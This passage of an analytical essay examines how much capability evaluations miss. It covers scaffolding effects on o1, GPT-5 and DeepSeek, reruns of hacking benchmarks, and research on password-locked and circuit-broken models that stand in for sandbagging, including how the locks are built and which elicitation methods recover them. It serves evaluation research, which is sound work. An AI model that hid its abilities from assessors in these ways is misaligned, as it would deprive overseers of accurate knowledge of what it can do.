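METR switched DeepSeek-V3 to Triframe after the model did badly with a simpler scaffold that worked well for most leading models, and its performance improved significantly. METR thought this was because DeepSeek had trained the model to be a chatbot and not an agent. The METR talk offers a similar guess about o1, that it "mostly tries to do things in one step" and that more training on long tasks would help it use a larger budget.

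METR ranked o1 above DeepSeek-V3 on the general tasks. It ran some models with different scaffolds that suited them better, so the ranking compares combinations of model and scaffold. This is fairer than using one scaffold for every model, but a model can still be at a disadvantage if METR has spent less time on it.

o1 did better on the research problems than o1-preview had. METR had collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts, who averaged a score of 0.64. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, with 16 hours per problem, matched an expert at the 28th percentile. o1 reached roughly the same level with a one-hour budget.

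This result is hard to compare directly with September's progress on two problems out of seven, because the model was different, METR had dropped one of the problems, and it had changed how agents spent their time. Instead of one long run, an agent could make many short runs, and METR kept the best result. In the talk, this change alone made a large difference for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it split eight hours into half-hour attempts. The speaker was unsure whether to count the gain. It is realistic for work that someone can easily restart and score automatically, but much real work is not like that. METR dropped the seventh problem because models could get a good score through lucky numbers, which repeated attempts would make more likely.

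METR also listed the limits of its methods in these early 2025 reports. Its agents might do better with more elicitation, and DeepSeek-R1 might do better with more than the eight million tokens METR allowed per run. METR had not checked whether the DeepSeek models could hide their abilities. Human times for the same task varied a great deal, and METR had data from only a few attempts. Other limits could make scores too high. METR discarded runs that ended in a server error, though a careless agent may have caused some of those errors. Tasks with automatic scoring are also tidier than real work, so success on them may not carry over to it.

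### Time, checkpoint or tailoring

Changes to the scaffold had the clearest effect. With them, METR raised o1-preview's performance from below that of the public models to level with the best of them within its short access period. The changes mostly adapted the scaffold to o1-preview rather than to METR's tasks. Changes fitted to the tasks should have helped other models about as much, but the effects on those models were smaller and mixed.

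It is still hard to say how much of this result is due to o1-preview itself. An agent that chooses among several options uses more computing than one that takes the first, so part of the gain may have come from the extra computing. When o1-preview advises another model, the score also partly reflects that model's skill. The capability is real in either case, since a user could build the same agent.

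Differences between checkpoints can be just as large. OpenAI gave a near-final version of o1-preview 12 attempts at each of more than a hundred hacking challenges. OpenAI reports that this version solved 26.7% of the high-school-level challenges and 2.5% of the professional-level ones. The final version solved 43% and 7.3%, respectively. An assessor who tested only the near-final version would have understated the released model's score even with perfect elicitation.

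The American institute's Cybench results help to distinguish the abilities of the full o1 from those of o1-preview. Both models faced the same challenges with the same limits, and o1 solved ten percentage points more. The standard error was about eight points for each, and the staff had adapted their agents to o1, so some of the difference could be due to chance or to that adaptation. METR's September scores for o1-preview and its later scores for o1 are harder to compare because at least two things changed between them, the model and the scaffold.

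A few days of work on the scaffold were enough for a substantial gain, though nobody measured the effect of time on its own. Outside developers had longer after the model's release, and scaffolds such as AIDE, which is designed for machine-learning problems, brought further substantial but not groundbreaking improvements in o1-preview's coding.

METR's ranking of o1-preview had barely changed by March 2025, when METR still placed it slightly below DeepSeek-R1, which had a time horizon of 35 minutes, and well below the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If six days of testing had missed a huge amount of ability on these tasks, one might expect it to have shown up by then. But METR may have been relying on its September runs, in which case the ranking would have stayed the same whatever o1-preview's true ability.

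## GPT-5's hacking ability before and after release

The most direct way to find out how much a test missed is to rerun the same model on the same tasks with a better set-up. Two teams did this with hacking tests in 2024, and both got much higher scores. In August 2025, the security company XBOW reported a similar jump for GPT-5, but it had not repeated OpenAI's tests, so its result is harder to interpret.

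### Two reruns in 2024

Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) includes tests in which a model must exploit a flaw in a small program. Meta gave the model the whole source file and asked for one input that would trigger the flaw. The model couldn't run the program, and the answer format left no room for reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, considered this unrealistically hard. Their Project Naptime gave models a debugger, a tool for running Python scripts, up to 16 steps per attempt and an automatic check of the answer.

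This raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows from 0.05 to 1.00, the jump that Barnett and Thiergart cite. Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's prompt and got 0.02 with one attempt and 0.20 with twenty, so extra attempts alone achieved little. The model never fully solved a task with Meta's prompt, and the 0.20 came entirely from half marks for partial progress.

Naptime's other headline figure, a rise in the top score from 0.24 to 0.76 on a harder set of memory flaws, overstates how much Naptime helped. GPT-4 Turbo, which got the 0.76, had scored 0.16 in Meta's paper, but the team had since changed the test environment to make crashes easier to reproduce, and some of Meta's tasks had an unintended easy solution. With those tasks repaired, and with the new environment and twenty attempts in both cases, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with Meta's prompt and 0.55 with Naptime, which is still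 a large gain.

Small details of the set-up also mattered. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, scored 0.26 on buffer overflows with Naptime and twenty attempts. When the team added one sentence to the prompt telling the model that it had to find a flaw and exploit it, the score rose to 0.72.

The other rerun came from Palisade Research, a group that studies AI systems' hacking abilities. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported a score of 95% on InterCode-CTF, a collection of high-school-level hacking puzzles. Earlier studies had reported 29% with Gemini 1.0 on 81 of the puzzles and 40% with GPT-4 on 100. Palisade tested better models on 85 puzzles, so the higher score does not reflect better elicitation alone.

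The paper also compares GPT-4o's scores under different set-ups. With the benchmark's original agent, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 puzzles on one attempt and 43 with ten attempts. Palisade then let the model write down a thought before each command, plan its approach, take up to 30 turns and see its full history. It also installed the tools that the model kept trying to use. GPT-4o then solved 79 puzzles within five attempts, or 81 if o1-preview wrote the plan. Undoing any one of these changes lowered the score by at most eight puzzles, so no single change explains the gain. The score rose steadily over the weeks that the work took.

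Some of the puzzles may have been in GPT-4o's training data. When Palisade told its agent to submit answers without solving the puzzles, it got nine right, most of them probably because they were easy to guess. But memorised answers would have helped the original agent too, so they can't account for most of the rise from 43 to 79.

OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o were less crude than the InterCode baseline. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model had ten attempts and up to 30 rounds of tool use per task, and solved 19% of the high-school-level challenges. Palisade used different tasks, so the two scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI reported that the model sometimes failed because it printed large files that used up the amount of text it could take in at once. Palisade had the same problem with about a tenth of its command outputs and fixed it by cutting long outputs short.

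### OpenAI's and Irregular's tests of GPT-5

OpenAI published the *GPT-5 System Card* on 7 August 2025, the day it released GPT-5. The card reports hacking results for the main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, and a smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI concluded that neither model reached the High threshold for hacking. But it treated the main model as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold in those areas.

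One set of tests was more than a hundred public hacking-contest challenges at high-school, university and professional level. The models worked on a Linux machine with common security tools, and OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times. The two versions of GPT-5 scored about the same, and no better than earlier releases. o3 still scored highest on the professional challenges, and ChatGPT agent, a product OpenAI had released shortly before, scored highest on the university ones.

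The other set simulated attacks on whole networks in five scenarios, four of light difficulty and one of medium difficulty. OpenAI ran each scenario 30 times. Neither the main model nor o3 solved any of them without help. With a rough plan from the testers, the main model occasionally solved two of the light ones.

The smaller model did better than the main one. It solved one light scenario twice without help. With hints, it solved that scenario consistently and two other light ones a few times, and it was the first model to solve the medium one. Two successes in 30 against none could easily be luck, but the results with hints are harder to explain that way. OpenAI said the smaller model probably did better because the main model typically ran for a shorter time.

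If a model scores lower than a smaller version because it stops sooner, the score probably understates its ability. METR would call such failures spurious if the model had plenty of budget left. OpenAI noted the difference in length but reported no rerun in which it pushed the main model to continue. Alongside the contest results, it repeated its usual warning that better scaffolding could substantially raise the scores.

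The security firm Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, tested GPT-5 on its own private challenges. The model had 50 turns per attempt and several attempts at each challenge. It solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Its average success rate was 51% on avoiding detection, 49% on simulated network attacks and 35% on finding and exploiting flaws.

These results were clearly better than o3's. GPT-5 solved several challenges that o3 had failed, did better on those that both could solve, and made progress on some hard ones without finishing them. Irregular nonetheless concluded that GPT-5 would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, mainly because it had solved no hard challenge. Four hard challenges are a small sample for that conclusion, since a model able to solve 30% of such challenges would still fail all four about a quarter of the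 time (0.7^4).

Irregular described the model as able to plan and carry out sophisticated attacks, but not reliably. It sometimes identified the right approach but didn't pursue it, either dismissing it as unlikely to work or trying a simpler idea that led nowhere. A person or a better scaffold could correct some of those decisions. Irregular had tried to get the model's best performance, but with one fixed limit on turns, and its results don't show how much better the model would have done with a different agent.

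### XBOW's announcement

XBOW sells an AI agent that looks for security flaws in web applications. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025), published eight days after GPT-5's release, compares the agent running on GPT-5 with the same agent running on the company's best previous engine, a mix of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini models.

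| Measure | Sonnet and Gemini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Share of the other engine's findings also found in a single run | 23% | 70% |
| Median steps to a working exploit | 24 | 17 |
| False alarms for one class of flaw | 18% | 0% |

XBOW had also demonstrated its agent at a security conference the week before, on live systems whose owners invite hackers to report flaws. XBOW repeated the run with GPT-5, and the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

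The size of the improvement depends on the measure. The benchmark score rose by a factor of 1.4, while the failure rate more than halved, from 45% to 21%. The live result nearly doubled. If the two overlap figures describe the same pair of lists, GPT-5's list of flaws was about three times as long as the other list (0.70 ÷ 0.23). Some of that difference may be chance, since a single run of either engine misses flaws that another run would find. XBOW gives its agent several tries in real engagements.

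De Moor and Ziegler credit the agent's design for much of this. XBOW made the agent's tools for language models, because models have trouble operating the ones that human testers use. Several agents specialise in different types of flaw, and a coordinator tracks their findings and decides which leads to follow. This could well compensate for the hesitation that Irregular saw, because following up a good lead no longer depends on one agent persisting with it.

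XBOW argued that OpenAI had tested the model "in isolation" and that a sufficiently powerful platform brought out much more, though it did not dispute OpenAI's scores. But its announcement contrasts GPT-5 only with OpenAI's own tests, in which the model looked no better than o3. The same system card included results from Irregular, which had already found a clear improvement over o3, so an attentive reader would have had some reason to expect a better hacking model.

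### What XBOW did and did not compare

Evidence of a gap would be GPT-5 scoring higher with XBOW's agent than with OpenAI's set-up on the same tasks. XBOW instead compared different models using the same agent, which scored 24 percentage points higher on XBOW's benchmark with GPT-5 than with Sonnet and Gemini.

| | OpenAI's set-up | XBOW's agent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tasks | GPT-5 about level with o3 | No published result |
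| XBOW's tasks | No published result | GPT-5 79%, Sonnet and Gemini 55% |

Results for the two empty cells would show whether there was a gap. The announcement does not rule out that OpenAI's set-up would have scored 75% on XBOW's tasks, in which case the platform added little. It also does not rule out that XBOW's agent, which its makers designed for web applications, would have failed all five of OpenAI's network scenarios.

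One piece of indirect evidence supports XBOW. De Moor and Ziegler write that they "didn't get much joy out of o3" in their agent, while GPT-5 was the best model they had ever used in it. OpenAI's tests had placed the two models about level, so those tests seem to have missed a difference that showed up clearly in XBOW's agent and in Irregular's challenges. This matters because OpenAI uses comparisons with earlier models when it judges a new one, though it doesn't show that OpenAI missed a dangerous capability.

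XBOW also chose the tasks and ran the tests, and it profits from a striking result. This is a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests, though not a reason to think the numbers are wrong. Repeating them matters more because XBOW picked its benchmark before anyone outside the company could examine how well it suited the agent.

In *GPT-5 is not a good web application tester in 2025*, a penetration tester who blogs as strayvoltage (2025) argues that most of the flaws XBOW has reported are probably "simple application bugs". XBOW had written up one of its finds at length, and the tester calls it perhaps the simplest possible example of its kind. The tester argues that XBOW does well because it can check a huge number of websites at once, and that well-run conventional scanners could do something similar.

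The tester also tried GPT-5 with another agent, Strix, on deliberately vulnerable websites. In two and a half days, using nearly seven million tokens, Strix found one flaw, and only after the tester had pointed it to the right place. The tester admits to a bias against AI, calls the trial unscientific, and stopped runs that seemed stuck for 40 minutes. XBOW argues that the agent makes the difference, so a bad result with a different agent doesn't contradict that claim.

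The point about simple bugs is the stronger one. Finding twice as many easy flaws does not make a model able to break into a well-defended organisation, and OpenAI's decision concerned severe harm. Still, attackers can do real damage by exploiting many simple flaws in live systems, so the number they can find matters as well as the difficulty of each.

A clean test would have run the released GPT-5 on one set of new tasks with both OpenAI's set-up and XBOW's agent, allowing each the same token budget and number of attempts. It would also have run o3 both ways, to find out whether the better agent helps models in general or GPT-5 in particular. Someone other than OpenAI and XBOW would have scored the results. A further run with a larger budget could then have separated the effect of the agent's design from the effect of letting it work for longer, which UK AISI has since studied. To show that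 OpenAI had made the wrong decision, the test would also have had to include the tasks on which OpenAI based it.

### GPT-5 on one network with five scaffolds

Four months after the release, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) came fairly close to this in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They ran GPT-5 with five scaffolds, including their own, ARTEMIS, on a large university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Ten human professionals searched the same network for vulnerabilities. The team scored each valid finding by its severity and by how difficult it was to find and exploit.

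| Scaffold running GPT-5 | Score | Valid findings | Professionals it outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 53.2 | 6 | 5 of 10 |
| Codex | 38.6 | 4 | 2 of 10 |
| CyAgent | 19.4 | 4 | None |
| Incalmo | 0 | 0 | None |
| MAPTA | 0 | 0 | None |

GPT-5 refused the task when run with MAPTA. With Incalmo, it stalled early because the scaffold imposed too rigid an order of steps. It did not refuse with ARTEMIS, so a tester who had tried only MAPTA would have recorded a score of zero because of the refusal rather than a lack of skill.

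ARTEMIS gives each part of the job to a separate agent with its own instructions, checks findings before submitting them, and summarises its progress so that it can work for many hours. The researchers counted its first ten hours of work. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours. Part of ARTEMIS's advantage therefore comes from working longer, but the ability to keep working is a feature of the scaffold, and an attacker could use it too.

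The difference between six valid findings and four is small, and most of the gap in scores comes from ARTEMIS finding harder or more serious flaws. The researchers say they had too few runs for proper statistical tests. Like XBOW, they were also testing a scaffold they had built.

Lin and colleagues also ran GPT-5 on Cybench, the hacking-contest challenges that the American institute had used for o1. ARTEMIS solved 48.6% and CyAgent 45.9%, a difference of about one challenge, which they attribute to chance. An elaborate scaffold helped a lot on a large network where the agent had to decide where to look, but hardly at all on short puzzles with a known target. If this holds more generally, OpenAI's contest scores for GPT-5 may have been about right, while its network simulations and any conclusions about real attacks were more likely to understate the model's ability.

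A further experiment supports this. The team picked four flaws that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then gave its GPT-5 version hints of varying detail. It found each flaw with at least one level of hint. The model could exploit these flaws once it knew roughly what to look for, so its main weakness was in noticing them.

Lin and colleagues also ran ARTEMIS with a mix of Claude, Gemini and older OpenAI models, with Claude Sonnet 4 doing most of the detailed work. This version scored 95.2, above nine of the ten professionals and far above the 53.2 ARTEMIS scored with GPT-5. XBOW found the opposite in its own agent, where GPT-5 easily beat a mix of Sonnet and Gemini. The mixes and tasks were different, and each ARTEMIS score comes from a single run, but even the ranking of models seems to depend on the scaffold.

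Palisade's researchers got strong results from GPT-5 with hardly any scaffolding. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered the model in three live hacking contests whose challenges were newly written, so it could not have memorised them. They pasted each challenge into ChatGPT with a two-line prompt, or used Codex. When an answer was wrong, they showed the model the error message and it corrected itself. GPT-5 came 25th of 368 teams in the hardest contest, just behind the team ranked third in the world, and finished in roughly the top tenth in the other two.

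A contest ranking can overstate a model's ability because many of the teams are casual entrants, and GPT-5 solved only ten challenges across all three contests. Because o3 did not compete in them, the results also cannot show whether GPT-5 was an advance. But in the three challenges that Reworr and colleagues describe in detail, they used GPT-5 Pro, a version that does more parallel computing. OpenAI's published hacking results cover the main and mini models but not Pro. Anyone with the right subscription could use Pro from the day of release.

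### The same model with two set-ups in 2026

The software around a model still matters as models become more capable. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this figure from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% for the same model with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. The benchmark doesn't test anything dangerous, but the comparison is unusually clear because one organisation ran the same model on the same benchmark with both set-ups.

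The set-ups differ mainly in what information the model retains. In the standard one, only the notes the model writes carry over from one move to the next. The adapted one also preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses the record of a long game, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize also reports an earlier comparison, from September, in which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with the adapted one. The adapted run cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so the higher score did not simply come from more computing.

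OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again after every move because the set-up at the time discarded its reasoning. The model later lost access to its oldest moves too. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex.

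ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard set-up, which lets it compare models from different developers under identical, minimal conditions, and it now publishes both scores. But in a danger assessment, if attackers can use the developer's ordinary product, testers have to use settings at least as good as that product's. For GPT-6.2 Astra on these games, the minimal set-up would have understated the result by almost 30 points.

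## Experiments on models with a deliberately hidden skill

Comparing two set-ups can show that the worse one missed something, but testers can't measure how much the better one also missed unless they know the model's true ability. In 2024, researchers at Redwood Research and the University of Cambridge hid a skill in a model themselves, so they knew how good it was. They could then score each elicitation method by how much of the skill it recovered.

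In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. The password stands for any prompt that would bring out the skill but the testers haven't thought of. A locked model can also stand for one that is sandbagging. *Password-locked models*, a forum post from Redwood Research, describes using locked models to find out how well a developer could hide a model's abilities.

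### Building the lock

For the programming version, the researchers started with Deepseek-7B-Coder, a small model that is good at code. They trained one copy further on GPT-4's solutions to produce a strong model. They then trained a much weaker model, Pythia-1B, to imitate the strong model, so that its attempts were genuine but poor.

Next they built a training set that paired prompts containing the password with the strong model's answers and all other prompts with the weak model's. A fresh copy of Deepseek-7B-Coder trained on this set learned to switch between the two skill levels. The password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Four-fifths of the weak examples contained a wrong password, presumably so that the model would respond only to the right one. The researchers used separate problems for the elicitation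 attempts and the final scoring.

Let L be the model's score without the password, P its score with the password, and A its score after someone has tried to elicit the skill without knowing the password. The share of the hidden skill that they recovered is

R = (A − L) / (P − L).

If a model scores 10% when locked and 90% with the password, a method that raises its score to 70% has recovered 75% of the hidden skill and left an elicitation gap of 20 points. The recovered share, R, can exceed 100% because training sometimes raises a model's score above what it gets with the password.

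### How many demonstrations fine-tuning needs

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on programming, competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They then fine-tuned each model on demonstrations (worked examples of correct answers).

On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance if the model trained on it hundreds of times. Using 512 demonstrations was not much better than using four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

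The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers used demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model, scores often stayed far below the password level no matter how many they used. They point out that this weakens the conclusions of some real assessments, such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

If testers have no good demonstrations but can check answers, they can use reinforcement learning. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers, trained on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the skill in programming and in explaining bugs. It worked poorly in mathematics because the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that there were too few correct answers to learn from. Testers would face the same difficulty with a real model that almost never succeeds at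 a dangerous task.

### A lock that goes deeper

Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to stop clever prompts from unlocking their models' hidden skills, and said the models were poorly suited to evaluating such prompts. If a hidden skill is easy to unlock, a weak elicitation method looks more effective than it is.

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues therefore made the lock harder to remove in *The Elicitation Game*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They gave a password-locked model a second round of training called circuit-breaking. Ordinary locking trains only the model's output, while circuit-breaking also trains its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, to differ when the password is absent. An elicitation method then has to undo this internal change as well as the bad answers the model was trained to give.

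Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that *The Elicitation Game* found both prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden multiple-choice knowledge, but only fine-tuning could recover hidden programming skill. Steering the model's activations failed, and *The Elicitation Game* recommended fine-tuning.

### What each method recovered

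Testers can use few-shot prompting or a prefilled answer without changing the model itself. Few-shot prompting puts several correctly answered questions in the prompt before the real one. With a prefilled answer, the tester starts the model's reply with words that commit it to answering correctly, and the model continues from there.

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried both methods and fine-tuning on four locked Mistral models of the two kinds used in *The Elicitation Game*. The "instruct" versions were trained further to follow instructions. The figures are accuracies, not shares of the hidden skill, and guessing on a four-option question gets about 25%.

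| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Random noise in the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

Prompting worked well on both ordinary locks but did no better than guessing on the circuit-broken instruct model, so the harder lock made a difference. Prompting can also lower a model's score. In a separate experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues told unlocked models to answer MMLU questions wrongly and then added five correct examples. Qwen3-32B rose from 27% to 73%, while Mistral-24B fell from 24% to 16%.

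The poor results for fine-tuning on the ordinary locks conflict with the other studies. Le and colleagues locked eleven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on school science questions, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the hidden skill. The choice of demonstrations may explain the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from MMLU, whereas the models in *The Elicitation Game* hide answers to WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to weapons and hacking. Fine-tuning seems to be the most reliable method when the demonstrations come from the task the model is hiding, and much less reliable otherwise.

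Steering usually means adding a fixed quantity to a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour. Le and colleagues offer an explanation for why this failed. In one locked model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a combination of activations had a value of about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until they had moved the value about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose steeply, so a smaller push had almost no effect.

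Their own method, reference-grafting, sets the value to its unlocked level. It recovered 94% to 101% across the eleven models, as well as 99% and 94% on two of the original password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game* and 44% on a third. But the researchers found the unlocked level by running the model with the password, which a real assessor wouldn't have. When they hid WMDP knowledge and used no password, the method recovered only about 28%. The results show that steering can work in principle, but they don't give assessors a substitute for fine-tuning.

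Circuit-breaking defeated grafting too. On a circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built themselves, every method they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered less than a fifth of the skill. On the original circuit-broken model, grafting seemed to recover 89% when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured, but the text it wrote was often incoherent, and coherent answers accounted for only 35%. Fine-tuning got the circuit-broken base model in the table to 58%, so how well circuit-breaking resists these methods depends on the model.

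Adding random noise to the weights would suit a hurried assessor best, since it needs no demonstrations. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) argue that noise may disrupt whatever holds the skill back before it destroys the skill. Their best results, out of many noise levels and several random draws, raised the scores of two password-locked models to three and five times their starting level. Le and colleagues recovered at most 3% of the skill with noise in any of their eleven models, so assessors can't rely on the method.

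### A trial against the clock

Most of these experiments had no deadline, but Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from UK AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, set one in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One group prepared five models, two of which had hidden skills, and a second group of three or four people had to identify those two. The second group had 160 person-hours, about one working week for four people, before it was allowed to train the models, and another 80 hours afterwards. It had developed most of its methods before the allotted time began.

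Both locked models were versions of Llama-3.3-70B that imitated a much smaller Llama model unless they received the password. Cedar did this on many kinds of task, and Oak did it only on hacking puzzles that required tools.

In the first phase, the testers relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Cedar improved less with these prompts than an ordinary small model did, and the testers concluded that Cedar was the only one of the five models safe to deploy.

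Once the testers could train the models, they fine-tuned Cedar on a single transcript of Claude solving a task. This raised Cedar's score above the password level, and the testers correctly changed their minds. But they ran out of time to do the same for tasks with tools, so they missed Oak. After the trial, Taylor and colleagues found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 percentage points.

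For Cedar, which hid its skills broadly, a demonstration of a single science question raised the hacking score by 17 points. But training Oak on demonstrations of programming or general reasoning changed nothing. An assessor therefore can't count on fine-tuning with harmless material to reveal a model's dangerous skills.

### What an assessor with a week can use

Assessors can't fine-tune a model if they can only send it prompts. Even with fine-tuning access, they need a correct demonstration of each kind of task in the test, and Tice and colleagues describe making such datasets as labour-intensive. Taylor and colleagues point out that open-ended research may have no reference answer to copy, and training a reasoning model on another model's transcripts could disrupt the way it reasons. With dangerous skills, a model may also be able to do something that no available expert can demonstrate.

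Further training of a small model takes little computing power. Greenblatt and colleagues needed about one hour on a single graphics chip for each fine-tuning run and three for reinforcement learning. A frontier model would need far more, but its developer already has the equipment. The assessor's staff time is harder to find. In 2024, METR expected a little fine-tuning to improve o1-preview's results, but it worked on the scaffold during its six days with the model.

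Even a short assessment has time for prefilled answers and few-shot prompts, if the developer's interface allows them. A large improvement would suggest that the model can do more than it first showed, but a score that stays low would not rule out a hidden skill, because Cedar had one and its score stayed low too.

Fine-tuning can also be informative about models whose weights the developer keeps private. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compared attacks that change a model's weights or activations with attacks that use only prompts. It found that the success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of prompt attacks that the researchers had held back. An assessor with training access may thus learn something about how well undiscovered prompts would work.

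### Locked skills and undeveloped ones

The main objection to all these experiments is that a skill locked on purpose may behave differently from one that testers have merely failed to bring out. It could be easier to recover, because the locked model has recently practised it in training. Greenblatt and colleagues accept this, and call their results "less informative for benign elicitation failures" than for deliberate sandbagging.

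The researchers also tested a related worry, that fine-tuning adds only a superficial lock to an existing skill. They trained tiny models from scratch on a toy task, with the skill locked from the start. Unlocking it took two to four times as many demonstrations as in models that had learned the task first, but still only a small number. This answers the worry about superficial locks, though only in a toy setting. It doesn't answer the worry about recent practice.

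A locked skill could also be harder to recover than one an ordinary model fails to show. Circuit-breaking is designed to resist elicitation, whereas a model that misreads its tools may need only a clearer instruction. Taylor and colleagues found some evidence that the elicitation used on locked models also helps ordinary ones. A single demonstration raised the score of a model with no lock by ten points on a set of difficult science questions.

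Without a password to check against, however, nobody can tell whether those ten points reflect an existing ability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes fine-tuning that brings out an existing ability from fine-tuning that teaches a new one, and notes that both can raise accuracy. Oak gained about 35 points from one demonstration but only 13 from its password, so the training did more than restore the hidden skill. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration because the opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves.

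This matters less when the goal is an upper bound on misuse. Attackers who can fine-tune the model could teach it the same skill, and for those who can't, the fine-tuned score errs toward overstating the risk.

A larger limit is that a password only reveals what a model can do in response to a prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues say their method doesn't measure what a model could gain from tools or a better scaffold. Those were the main sources of improvement for o1-preview and for GPT-5 on the university network, so a method that recovers 95% of a locked skill could still miss most of a gap like the ones in those two cases.

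## GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: an assessment that checked whether it was too low

Assessors can't unlock a new model with a password to see what they missed. They can only change the set-up, rerun the tests and see how far the score moves. METR did this in November 2025 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for long programming jobs. In two weeks, it found several reasons why its estimate might be too low, but none big enough to change its conclusion. This is the best evidence so far that a short assessment can be adequate.

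In *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2025), METR assessed only whether this model, or any that OpenAI might develop in the following six months, could bring about either of two dangers. One was AI that made AI researchers more than ten times faster. The other was "rogue replication", in which a model acquires the resources to run independently of humans and keeps them when people try to shut it down. METR did not assess misuse or help with weapons. It thought both dangers were a long way off, so an error in the score mattered only if it was large enough to change that conclusion.

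### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's main measure was the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. To compute it, METR first times people on the tasks, as it describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They are professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they are new to the task, as a freelancer would be. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an estimate if there are no reliable timings. The model then attempts every task, normally six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

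p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, or the task length at which that chance is one half, and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, h was 2 hours 42 minutes, and p was 80% at about 30 minutes. These values imply that b is about 0.8, which gives the model roughly a 29% chance on an eight-hour task and 16% on a twenty-hour one.

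The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and a model usually finishes them several times faster than a person. It also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 to 350 minutes. Much of that width reflects how the estimate would change with different tasks. METR used 170 tasks, but *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 between one and four hours long, the range in which this estimate falls.

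The human timings add further error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time, the time the best horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A single horizon is therefore a rough figure, but comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because the same errors affect all of them.

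### Two weeks in November 2025

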